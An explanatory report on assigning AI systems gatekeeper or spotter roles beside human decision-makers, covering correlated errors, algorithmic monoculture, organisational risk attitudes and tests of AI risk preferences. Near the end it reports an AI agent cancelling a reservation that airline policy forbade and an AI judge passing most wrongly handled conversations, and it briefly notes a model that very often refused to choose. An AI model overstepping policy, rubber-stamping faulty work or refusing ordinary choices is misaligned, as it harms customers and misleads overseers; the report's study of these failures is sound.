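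A person and an AI can both miss the same problem even when the correlation between their errors is low. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. People's and models' errors were largely uncorrelated. The models never called a real photograph fake, so as gatekeepers they would have blocked no genuine evidence. But they detected only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best image generators, and people did no better than chance on the same generator's images. Even if their errors were independent, a person and a model would both miss nearly half of those fakes.

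One reason very different judges fail together is that some cases are hard for all of them. In the 1980s, software engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 versions each went through a million tests and failed together far more often than independence predicted, because some inputs were harder for everyone. Language models may also repeat human errors because they learn largely from text that people wrote.

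A person and an AI that notice different things make fewer of the same mistakes. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* reports on 26 breast cancers that only the AI or only the human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the people missed. The sample excluded cancers that both missed, so it can't show how common those are. A lender could similarly give the loan officer and the AI different evidence, such as an interview and a credit record, though a forged document in both files could still mislead both.

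### Measuring the overlap before choosing a role

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and an AI err on the same cases before adopting it. Clinicians first record their own verdict on each case without seeing the AI's, since they may copy its errors if they see it. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the AI on the same information and compares both verdicts with the correct answer. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8%, only the AI on 6%, and both on 1.5%. That is about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent.

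That example has a correlation of only about 0.1. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation multiplies the number of shared errors. Suppose the officer and the AI both improved until each approved only 2% of bad applications. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same bad application in 0.04% of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, that would rise to 0.63%, about sixteen times as many.

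Rare errors also mean that an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence, and requiring a larger sample if the result is too uncertain to tell. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Most single organisations could detect a serious overlap but could not show that there was none. A lender also never learns whether an applicant whom both the human and the AI rejected would have repaid.

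### From one decision to a thousand

A different kind of correlation arises when an AI repeats its own mistake across many applications, as in the earlier example of an AI that misjudges one kind of borrower. An officer can misjudge the same kind of borrower, but this affects only the applications that officer reads.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 bad applications a year and approves 2% of them. It should expect 20 bad loans. If errors have a correlation of c between any two applications, the standard deviation of the yearly number is

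√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × c))

where n is the number of applications and p the error rate. With independent errors the result is 4.4, so most years bring between about 15 and 25 bad loans. With a correlation of just 0.05 it is 31.6. At $8,000 for each bad loan, the expected loss is $160,000 in both cases, but the standard deviation rises from about $35,000 to $253,000.

The number of bad loans can't fall below zero, so a spread this wide must come from occasional very bad years. Li and Hai's shared-factor model, known in banking as the Vasicek model of credit risk, gives an idea of the pattern. With the same average and correlation, the median year has about 9 bad loans, but one year in a hundred has about 150 or more. A lender that tried out the AI for a year would probably see fewer errors than the long-run average and conclude that the system was better than it is.

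Handling more applications doesn't solve the problem. If the errors are independent, a lender with 100,000 bad applications expects 2,000 bad loans, with a standard deviation of 44, or about 2% of the expected number. If the errors have a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 3,100, more than one and a half times the expected number, as it was for the smaller lender.

The AI's role determines which of its blind spots can do the most damage. Suppose the AI always approves a certain type of bad applicant, and 100 of them apply. If the AI is a gatekeeper and the officer judges them as usual, the lender makes 20 of these loans instead of the normal 2. If the AI is a spotter, the lender makes all 100. If the AI instead always rejects a certain type of good applicant, and 100 of them apply, the lender rejects them all when the AI is a gatekeeper, but still approves the 80 that the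 officer accepts when it is a spotter. A gatekeeper therefore limits the bad loans that one AI failure can cause, but not the number of good customers the lender turns away.

### One model at many organisations

The same failure can spread across organisations. Suppose ten lenders each use an AI gatekeeper with the usual accuracy, and each turns away 28% of good applicants. If all their judgements are independent, all ten would reject only about three good applicants in a million. If the lenders use the same AI and it sees the same data each time, the 10% of good applicants whom it rejects can't borrow from any of the ten. Each lender still rejects 28%, so it couldn't detect this from its own records. A shared spotter can't shut anyone out, but a bad applicant whom it approves can borrow from all ten lenders.

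Kleinberg and Raghavan named this situation "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that all plant one vulnerable crop. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Creel and Hellman object that it can shut the same people out everywhere, which is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call this effect outcome homogenisation. They proposed measuring it as the share of people who fail everywhere, divided by the share expected if the decisions were independent. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them from the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how the developers adapted it.

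Some of the same researchers have since measured exclusion in real hiring, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). They obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its algorithms act largely as gatekeepers, because an employer is unlikely to consider anyone they don't recommend. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If rejections were independent and occurred at the average rate of 42%, the figure would be about 3%. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, which is also more than chance predicts, although only 522 people applied for exactly ten.

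For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms that did not share a screening company. The share of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. The researchers also ran a sample of real applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But people who applied to a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

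This is good evidence that one supplier's rejections fall repeatedly on the same people, but it doesn't show that those rejections are shared errors, because the data contain no independent measure of who would have done the job well. The records also end in 2022 and cover an unusual kind of test.

Using different AI suppliers may not help much. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have excluded 0.3%. All the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

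In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the exclusion argument is weaker than it looks. If three people compete for two jobs, one misses out whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When firms share one, the first hires its favourite and the second hires the runner-up from the same list. Sharing an algorithm changes who misses out, but not how many people do. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

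The argument works well for hiring, where vacancies are limited, but less well for lending. Within the limits of its funds, a lender can lend to everyone who meets its standard, and it doesn't turn to weaker applicants because a rival has already served the best ones. When a shared gatekeeper rejects a good borrower, this doesn't free up a loan for another good borrower. The total number of wrong rejections across all lenders may therefore not change much, but the same people receive all of them.

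Hedden and Raghavan accept a different objection, that a shared algorithm loses information that several independent judgements would provide. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can hurt the firms themselves. In its model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, using either their own recruiters or a more accurate shared algorithm. The second firm to hire often does better with a fresh ranking than with the second name on the list the first firm used. Under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can therefore be accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though both would make better hires if neither used it.

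The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on it for a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan point out that one shared algorithm could recover the lost information by combining many different ones, although they are unsure whether this is practical. The combined algorithms would have to make different mistakes, and the mistakes of today's language models overlap, which limits the possible gain.

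## How each role changes the organisation's attitude to risk

The AI's role also affects how willing an organisation is to accept a gamble, such as the loan to a new restaurant. Economists describe a person's attitude to gambles with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The person prefers the option with the higher average number. Someone whose function is a straight line is risk-neutral and cares only about the average outcome. Someone whose function flattens as outcomes improve is risk-averse, because a loss lowers the number more than an equal gain raises it.

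Csaszar and Eklund showed how to derive a utility function for an organisation, which is the one a single person would need in order to approve and reject as the organisation does. They show clearly that unanimity and polyarchy set very different standards for approval. They also conclude that unanimity makes an organisation more cautious and polyarchy makes it bolder, but the case for this is weaker because it depends on a step that doesn't match how a committee votes on a gamble.

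### From the members' utilities to the organisation's

The model starts by turning each member's utility into an approval probability. Suppose a project has value x, and a member's utility from it is u, where zero means that the member is indifferent between approving and rejecting. Each judgement also contains a random error, and the member approves if the utility plus the error is above zero. Csaszar and Eklund assume that the errors follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, which gives a simple formula:

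approval probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u))

A member with a utility of 0 approves half the time, one with a utility of 2 approves 88% of the time, and one with a utility of −2 approves 12% of the time. Some randomness is realistic, because people's choices between gambles are only about 75% to 85% consistent on average, according to evidence cited by Chen and Liu (2026) in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*.

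The model then combines the members' approval probabilities under unanimity or polyarchy, as before. Next, it inverts the first formula to find the utility that would make one person approve equally often. This utility is the log-odds of approval, the natural logarithm of the approval probability divided by the rejection probability. In the running example, the officer approves 80% of good applications (log-odds of 1.39) and the AI approves 90% (2.20). Together they approve 72% (0.94) with the AI as gatekeeper and 98% (3.89) with the AI as spotter.

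Both organisational functions follow from a little algebra. Call the members A and B. According to the first formula, one divided by A's approval probability is 1 + e^(−u_A), and the same holds for B. Under unanimity, one divided by the organisation's approval probability is therefore (1 + e^(−u_A)) × (1 + e^(−u_B)). For a single person with utility u it would be 1 + e^(−u). Setting the two equal and cancelling the 1 on each side gives

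u_unanimity = −ln(e^(−u_A) + e^(−u_B) + e^(−u_A − u_B))

Under polyarchy, the same steps with rejection probabilities give

u_polyarchy = ln(e^(u_A) + e^(u_B) + e^(u_A + u_B))

Exponentials grow so quickly that the largest of the three terms usually outweighs the others. In the formula for unanimity, the largest term comes from the lowest of three numbers: A's utility, B's utility and their sum. The organisation's utility is therefore close to that lowest number, and at most 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) below it. Under polyarchy, the organisation's utility is close to the highest of the same three numbers, and at most 1.1 above it.

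The sum of the members' utilities matters when they agree. If both have a utility of −2, each approves 12% of the time, but under unanimity a project passes only if both err at once, which happens 1.4% of the time. That corresponds to an organisational utility of −4.2, close to the sum. Under polyarchy, two members who both like a project reject it only if both err, so the organisation favours it more strongly than either member does. These results assume that the members err independently. If A and B always erred together, neither formula would include the sum.

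Neither formula makes a group's utility an average of its members' utilities. Earlier research on joint decisions, such as a family's choice of holiday, assumed that it is one.

### A bet of plus or minus ten

To show the effect on risk, Csaszar and Eklund give A the utility 5 + x and B the utility −5 + 3x. Both functions are straight lines, so both members are risk-neutral. B is harder to please, since A is indifferent to a project that loses 5 and B to one that gains about 1.7. The organisation considers a bet that pays +10 or −10 with equal probability.

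| | Utility at −10 | Utility at +10 | Average | Certainty equivalent | Chance of winning required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 25% |
| B alone | −35 | 25 | −5 | 0 | 58% |
| Unanimity | −40 | 15 | −12.5 | −2.5 | 73% |
| Polyarchy | −5 | 40 | 17.5 | +4.4 | 11% |

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a decision-maker values as highly as the bet. Under unanimity, the bet has an average utility of −12.5, the same as a sure loss of 2.5. Under polyarchy, the bet is as good as a sure gain of 4.4. The last column gives the chance of winning, p, at which the average utility is zero. For unanimity, 15p − 40(1 − p) = 0, so p is 40 ÷ 55, or 73%.

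On these figures, both organisations have attitudes to risk that neither member has, because the organisations' utility functions bend and the members' do not. Under unanimity, each unit of value adds 4 to the organisation's utility when the project is a large loss but only 1 when it is a large gain. Under polyarchy, each unit adds 1 for a large loss and 4 for a large gain.

### Strictness and risk aversion

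The table's certainty equivalents come from averaging the organisational function over the two outcomes. But that function describes how often the members approve projects of known value, and a committee considering a bet votes once on the whole bet, not separately on each outcome. In the standard model of noisy choice between gambles, which Chen and Liu use, each person works out the average utility of the whole gamble, and the random error applies to that average.

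For this bet, A's average utility is 5 and B's is −5, so A approves it 99.3% of the time and B 0.7% of the time. It passes 0.7% of the time under unanimity and 99.3% of the time under polyarchy. A project that is certain to pay nothing also gives A a utility of 5 and B a utility of −5, so its approval rates are the same. Under either rule, the bet's certainty equivalent is therefore 0, which is its average payoff, and the organisation treats the bet as a risk-neutral person would.

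The averaged function also predicts the wrong approval rate. An average utility of −12.5 implies that unanimity would approve the bet about four times in a million, but the actual rate is nearly seven in a thousand. The required chance of winning also changes if members vote on the whole bet. Under unanimity, the bet passes half the time when the chance of winning is 58%, which is what B, the stricter member, requires. Under polyarchy, it passes half the time when the chance is 25%, which is what A, the more lenient member, requires.

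The certainty equivalents don't fit members who can foresee the outcome either. Both rules would then approve nearly every +10 and reject nearly every −10, leaving no gamble to value. The figures would fit a firm that told a single manager to score each outcome as the committee would and then average the scores, but few firms work like that.

More generally, a group's choices between gambles may not fit any utility function, even if most of its members' individual choices do. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two related choices between a safe and a risky option. Anyone who follows a utility function must choose safe both times or risky both times. Suppose 30% of people choose safe twice, 30% choose risky twice, and 40% choose safe and then risky. Most people are consistent, but 57% of random groups of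 three would choose safe and then risky by majority vote. In the paper's experiment with 156 students, voting made groups less consistent than individuals in one of two such tasks.

Csaszar and Eklund apply their functions to competition between firms and to contracts with suppliers. In the competition model, two firms choose how much to produce before they know demand. Output is highest when both are polyarchies, although both would earn more if they were cautious and produced less. In the contract model, a firm run by unanimity offers its supplier stronger incentives because it is more worried about low output. Both results come from averaging the organisational function over uncertain outcomes, so they may not hold for a firm whose members vote on each plan as a whole.

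The same two people almost never approve a break-even gamble under the gatekeeper rule and almost always approve it under the spotter rule, so the rule largely determines how many gambles the firm takes on. Under each rule, the firm is just as strict with safe projects of the same average value, so the difference is not one of appetite for risk, though an outsider could easily mistake it for that. A lender that installs a risk-neutral gatekeeper to avoid volatile loans will therefore also turn away safe loans with thin margins.

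### When the members are risk-averse themselves

Csaszar and Eklund also consider two risk-averse members. A has the utility function 10(1 − e^(−x/10)) and B has 10(1 − e^(−x/5)), which makes B more risk-averse than A. The table compares the two ways of calculating certainty equivalents for the ±10 bet, first for the straight-line members and then for these two.

| | Straight-line members, voting on the whole bet | Straight-line members, averaged function | Risk-averse members, voting on the whole bet | Risk-averse members, averaged function |
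|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 | −4.3 | −4.3 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| Unanimity | 0 | −2.5 | −6.2 | −6.7 |
| Polyarchy | 0 | +4.4 | −4.3 | −1.3 |

When members vote on the whole bet, the organisation's certainty equivalent lies between theirs. If both members prefer a sure amount to the bet, each approves the sure amount more often, and so does the organisation under either rule. The reverse holds if both prefer the bet. A voting rule therefore can't create a risk aversion that no member has, but it can change which member's risk aversion the organisation's is closer to. Here, the organisation is about as cautious as B under unanimity and as cautious as A under polyarchy.

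*Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that if a model combines random error with exponential utility functions like those behind these figures, the more risk-averse of two people can choose the riskier option more often. The same is true of another family of utility functions that economists commonly use. In the paper's example from that family, Anne is more risk-averse than Bob and less erratic. Offered a sure $8 or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If all the amounts triple, the model predicts 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob. How often a person or an AI approves gambles is therefore a poor measure of risk aversion by itself, because it also depends on how erratic the judgements are and on the size of the stakes.

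Even when no member dislikes risk, errors can also lead unanimity to reject many good proposals that are hard to judge, and polyarchy to accept many bad ones. A new kind of business may be harder to judge than a familiar one, so members may make larger errors. Suppose a proposal has a utility of 2 for each of two members. It passes 78% of the time under unanimity and 99% under polyarchy, but if the errors double in size, these rates fall to 53% and 93%. For a proposal with a utility of −2, doubling the errors raises the approval rate from 1% to 7% under unanimity, and from 22% to 47% under polyarchy.

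All these calculations assume that members vote as they would if deciding alone. Jagau and Offerman (2018), in *Defaults, normative anchors, and the occurrence of risky and cautious shifts*, explain that this assumption is correct for anyone who maximises average utility, because a vote matters only when it changes the result. The assumption can be wrong for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose someone values each extra unit of money equally but treats a 70% chance of winning as 49% (0.7 squared). Offered a sure 4 or a 70% chance of 10, this person values the gamble at 4.9 and takes it.

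Now suppose the gamble also needs a second person's approval, which comes half the time, and that everyone gets the sure 4 otherwise. A vote for the gamble then means a 35% chance of 10, a 50% chance of 4 and a 15% chance of nothing. Squaring the chance of getting at least each amount, as before, gives this vote a value of 3.6. That is less than 4, so requiring unanimity makes this person more cautious, and they vote for the sure 4. But in Jagau and Offerman's experiment, people moved towards the fallback option only slightly more often than away from it, and the difference was not statistically significant. They moved much more clearly towards what most of their group preferred.

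Another experiment even found a shift towards risk under unanimity. Brunette, Cabantous and Couture (2015), in *Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment*, had 60 students make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, both alone and in groups of three. Those under a unanimity rule chose the safer lottery 5.40 times on average when alone and 4.97 times in the group. Choices under majority rule didn't change significantly. But groups under unanimity had to agree on a lottery within five rounds, and disagreement didn't lead to the safer one. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of a gatekeeper, because nobody held a veto that favoured caution. Csaszar and Eklund suggest testing this more directly by measuring each member's utility function and checking whether the group's choices match the prediction.

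### Larger groups and opposed preferences

Adding members makes both rules more extreme. If each of three members has the utility x, a project worth −5 has an organisational utility of −15 under unanimity, and one worth +5 has a utility of 3.9. Under polyarchy, the figures are −3.9 and 15. Csaszar and Eklund interpret this as growing risk aversion under unanimity and growing risk-seeking under polyarchy. But if the members vote on whole gambles, adding members again changes how strict the rule is. Under unanimity, a break-even gamble passes 50% of the time with one member, 25% with two and 12.5% with three. Under polyarchy, it passes 75% of the time with two members and 87.5% with three. A sure zero would pass as often as the break-even gamble at every size.

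The members in these examples all want x to be higher, but sometimes one member likes what another dislikes. Csaszar and Eklund describe an academic department in which one faction wants to hire theorists and the other wants empirical researchers. If x is a candidate's position between the two, one faction's utility is 1 + x and the other's is −1 − 0.5x. Under unanimity, only candidates near the middle have a reasonable chance, and even the one with the best chance gets the job only about 20% of the time. Under polyarchy, the department readily hires from both extremes and is least likely to hire from the middle, though a candidate there still gets the job about 63% of the time.

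The same could happen if an AI's training led it to favour applicants the officer tends to reject. Suppose the officer prefers new businesses and the AI prefers long credit histories. Using the AI as a gatekeeper would leave the lender with a few compromise borrowers, while using it as a spotter would produce two separate groups of borrowers, each acceptable to only one of the two judges. Neither result would resemble an average of the two preferences.

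### Combining the AI's disposition with its role

Csaszar and Eklund propose extending their model to an AI, but they don't test the idea or work through an example. The calculation is simple. Suppose the officer's utility is x, a cautious AI's is x − 2 and a permissive AI's is x + 2. If a project is worthless (x = 0), the cautious AI approves it 12% of the time and the permissive one 88%.

| | Bad project (x = −3) approved | Worthless project (x = 0) approved | Good project (x = 3) approved | Value needed for a 50% chance |
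|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 4.7% | 50% | 95.3% | 0 |
| Cautious gatekeeper | 0.03% | 6% | 69.6% | 2.2 |
| Permissive gatekeeper | 1.3% | 44% | 94.6% | 0.2 |
| Cautious spotter | 5.4% | 56% | 98.7% | −0.2 |
| Permissive spotter | 30.4% | 94% | over 99.9% | −2.2 |

The AI's disposition affects how much the officer's approval rate changes, but not the direction of the change. A cautious gatekeeper and a permissive spotter have large effects. A permissive gatekeeper rarely uses its veto, and a cautious spotter rarely approves what the officer has rejected, so the final decisions stay close to the officer's own. These two are also more selective. The permissive gatekeeper, for example, removes nearly three-quarters of the bad projects that the officer would approve and almost none of the good ones. This fits the earlier result that a gatekeeper's cut-off should be more lenient than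 that of an AI deciding alone, and a spotter's should be stricter.

The AI's role affects the approval rate for the worthless project more than its disposition does. Moving either AI from gatekeeper to spotter raises the rate by 50 percentage points, from 6% to 56% for the cautious AI and from 44% to 94% for the permissive one. Replacing the cautious AI with the permissive one in the same role raises it by 38 points. A lender that changes an AI's role without reconsidering its settings could therefore change its lending more than by buying a different system.

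The cautious AI in this table is strict but not risk-averse. Its utility is linear, so the middle column applies equally to a sure zero and to a gamble that breaks even on average. Suppose instead that the AI is risk-averse, with utility 10(1 − e^(−x/10)), as for member A above, while the officer's utility is still x. With this AI as gatekeeper, the pair approves a sure zero 25% of the time but the ±10 bet only 0.2% of the time. With it as spotter, approvals of the sure zero rise from the officer's 50% to 75%, while approvals of the bet stay at 50%. This AI would therefore screen out volatile loans as a gatekeeper, and as a spotter it would add safe loans but few volatile ones.

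Developers have more control over an AI's strictness than an employer usually has over an officer's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, notes that developers can specify how a machine trades false positives against false negatives, while people may be hard to train to a particular balance and may apply it inconsistently. Moving a cut-off doesn't change an AI's attitude to risk, though. An AI that scores loans by expected profit is risk-neutral wherever the lender sets the cut-off, because two loans with the same expected profit get the same score however much their outcomes vary. To make the AI risk-averse, the lender would have to change the score, for example by subtracting an amount that grows with the spread of possible outcomes.

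## How to find out what the AI tends to approve

A cautious AI and a permissive one have very different effects in the same role, so an organisation should find out which it has before assigning it a role. How readily an AI approves depends on its training, its prompt (the written instructions it works under) and the cut-off for approval. A lender that buys its AI from a supplier can set the prompt and perhaps the cut-off, but it seldom knows much about the training.

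An AI's description of its own caution may not match what it does. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites an experiment in which instructions to adopt a personality changed how models described their self-control, but not how much risk they took in a card game. Questionnaires can also hide differences between models. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small models a standard 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. All six scored as "average", although their choices between lotteries followed quite different patterns.

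There is some evidence, though, that an AI's stated attitude to risk predicts its choices. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and the answers predicted how much of $10 each would put into a risky asset. Such answers may help to rank models, but they don't give a lender the numbers it needs to choose a role. To get those, it has to observe the AI choosing between gambles or deciding past cases.

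### Choices between sure amounts and bets

The gamble test offers the AI one bet against a series of sure amounts. The amount at which it switches is its certainty equivalent. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with the utility function −e^(−0.01x) and a coin flip between $100 and nothing. The average of e^(−1) and e^0 is 0.684, and the sure amount with the same utility is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. An AI with this function would choose the bet over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. A tester who sees the AI switch at $38 can work backwards to the coefficient of 0.01, then use the function to predict the AI's choices between other bets.

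The previous section's formula for turning utilities into approval probabilities is approximate for people. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that a formula of this kind is exact for a language model that must answer with a single letter, A or B. The model computes a score for each letter, and the chance of A rather than B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/τ)), where d is A's score minus B's and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the developer has published the model's internals, a tester can read d directly.

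Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return μ and standard deviation σ, and fitted this function:

utility = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

A β of zero means only the expected return matters, and a higher β means more risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%. The least risk-averse model would choose the second portfolio, and the most risk-averse would choose the first.

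A fitted function is useful only if it predicts new choices. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best function for each model predicted between 60% and 94% of them, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory, a leading account of how people weigh gambles, described the choices of Google's Gemma-2-9B. However, *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that language models have coherent value systems, and the models in the portfolio experiment rarely ranked options inconsistently. A lender should therefore check how well the function predicts its own model's choices before relying on it.

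### How far the answer depends on the question

Some models' attitudes to risk change with how the options are presented. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios into a compact table, the β of their most risk-averse model, Ministral 3, fell from 0.011 to 0.004, enough to reverse its choice in the example above. The order of the options also decided 42% of choices when the two portfolios were about equally attractive, 14% when a higher return came with more risk, and none when one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk.

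Most of the latest models are steadier. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens, which gives a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. Rewording the offer hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, but Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time.

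A model can be steady under rewording and still change its attitude when the situation changes. For several models, it mattered who would receive the tokens:

| Model | Certainty equivalent, deciding for itself | Certainty equivalent, deciding for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

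The size of the bet matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it valued the bet at about 8% less than its average. Claude Sonnet 5's discount grew from 10% to 24%. A lender that tests its AI on small loans could therefore underestimate how cautious the AI will be with large ones. Language may matter as well. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), two ChatGPT models predicted survey respondents' choices between lotteries. The predictions were more risk-averse than the real choices, and they were further off in Chinese than in English.

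The gamble test also states the odds, whereas a lender's AI has to estimate them. An AI that turns down a restaurant loan may be averse to risk or may overestimate the chance of default. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having six models rate the danger of a situation and then choose an action. The tasks were flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money. At a given level of perceived danger, five of the models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. A result from one field is therefore a reasonable first guess about another, but the AI still needs testing there.

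### Safety training and caution

Ouyang and colleagues found that safety training can make a model much more cautious. They trained Mistral 7B, a small model whose answers had been mostly risk-neutral, to be harmless, helpful and honest. Afterwards, 98% of its answers were risk-averse. When they used it to forecast companies' investment from earnings call transcripts, its average forecast score fell from 0.124 before the training to 0.001 after it. Telling the model to love risk did not easily undo the change.

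That experiment used one small model, and later evidence suggests that the effect isn't inevitable. All commercial models now go through some form of safety training, yet most of those that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to risk-neutral. The main exceptions came from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, and Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose. A lender therefore can't assume that a safety-trained model will be cautious.

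A developer can also set the AI's attitude to risk deliberately. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards a β of 0.0045 and then measured 0.0046. Dhoot and colleagues trained models on a written description of a risk-averse character. Google's Gemma models took on the character more readily than Alibaba's Qwen models, but the largest Gemma became too cautious on every borderline bet. Prompting takes less work than training and can have large effects, but only while the prompt remains in place. On Wang and colleagues' questionnaire, where a higher score means more tolerance for risk, one Qwen model scored 16 with a cautious prompt and 45 with an aggressive one.

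### Labelled cases

To measure how often the AI is right, the lender needs past applications that it knows to be good or bad, because even a perfect measurement of risk attitude would not show this. The lender runs the AI on these applications with the prompt and cut-off it intends to use, and records the approval rates for good ones (a_G) and bad ones (a_B). These rates go into the earlier formulas for each role. If the officer and the AI may make errors on the same applications, the lender should also count separately the cases that the officer approved, where a gatekeeper's veto matters, and those that the officer rejected, where a spotter's approval matters.

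The two rates don't show why the AI rejects some loans. One AI might turn down a random tenth of good loans, while another turns down the most volatile tenth. Both have an a_G of 90%, but the second makes the lender's portfolio safer and probably less profitable. Only the gamble test or a closer look at the rejected loans would show the difference.

An AI can err far more often in one direction than the other. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied AI agents that handled airline and retail customers in tau2-bench, a set of simulated tasks. A second AI, the judge, read each conversation and passed or failed it. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the conversation.

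Two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 conversations, and Im weighted the results to represent them all. The agent had handled 43.2% of the conversations incorrectly. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. It therefore approved 39.9 ÷ 43.2, or 92%, of the incorrectly handled conversations (a_B) and 1 − 1.8 ÷ 56.8, or 97%, of the correctly handled ones (a_G). The judge approved nearly everything, but a lender that tested only for consistency would have been reassured, because the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice.

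The next table pairs judges that have these rates with the loan officer as gatekeepers, assuming their errors are independent. It includes a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrongly passed 13.1% of conversations and wrongly failed 13.2%.

| Gatekeeper | a_G | a_B | Pair's wrong rejections | Pair's wrong approvals | Loss at K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (officer alone) | – | – | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
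| AI from the running example | 90% | 10% | 28% | 2% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97% | 92% | 23% | 18% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 30% | 39% | 6% | 0.63 |

The lenient judge is a weak gatekeeper because it rarely uses its veto. It would save the lender about $14,000, while the AI in the running example would save $256,000. As a spotter it would be far worse, since the pair would approve 94% of bad applications.

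Giving the AI more information did not reliably help. When Im gave GPT-4.1-mini the company's policy document, it still passed all eleven conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol passed none of those eleven, down from six, and only 2 of the 53 in which the agent made the wrong decision about whether to change the customer's data, down from 19. But it also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct conversations, up from 11, so adding the policy had much the same effect as raising the cut-off. On these small samples, the policy would improve a gatekeeper beside the loan officer only if K were above about 6.5.

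Not all automatic evaluators are lenient. Im cites AgentRewardBench, a 2025 study of AI agents that use websites, in which rule-based checks understated how often the agents succeeded. A simple rule can also work well as a veto. Im's rule checked only whether the task called for a database change and whether one had occurred. It caught all eleven forbidden changes and wrongly rejected only two of the fully correct conversations, but it could not detect the right kind of change with the wrong content.

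The labels can be unreliable. Im's two labellers at first agreed on whether the agent had followed policy in only 65% of cases, and in 74% after clarifying the criterion. No evaluator matched their final labels better than simply labelling every conversation compliant. If experienced loan officers disagree that often about which past applications were good, the measured a_G and a_B will partly depend on whose opinion the lender used.

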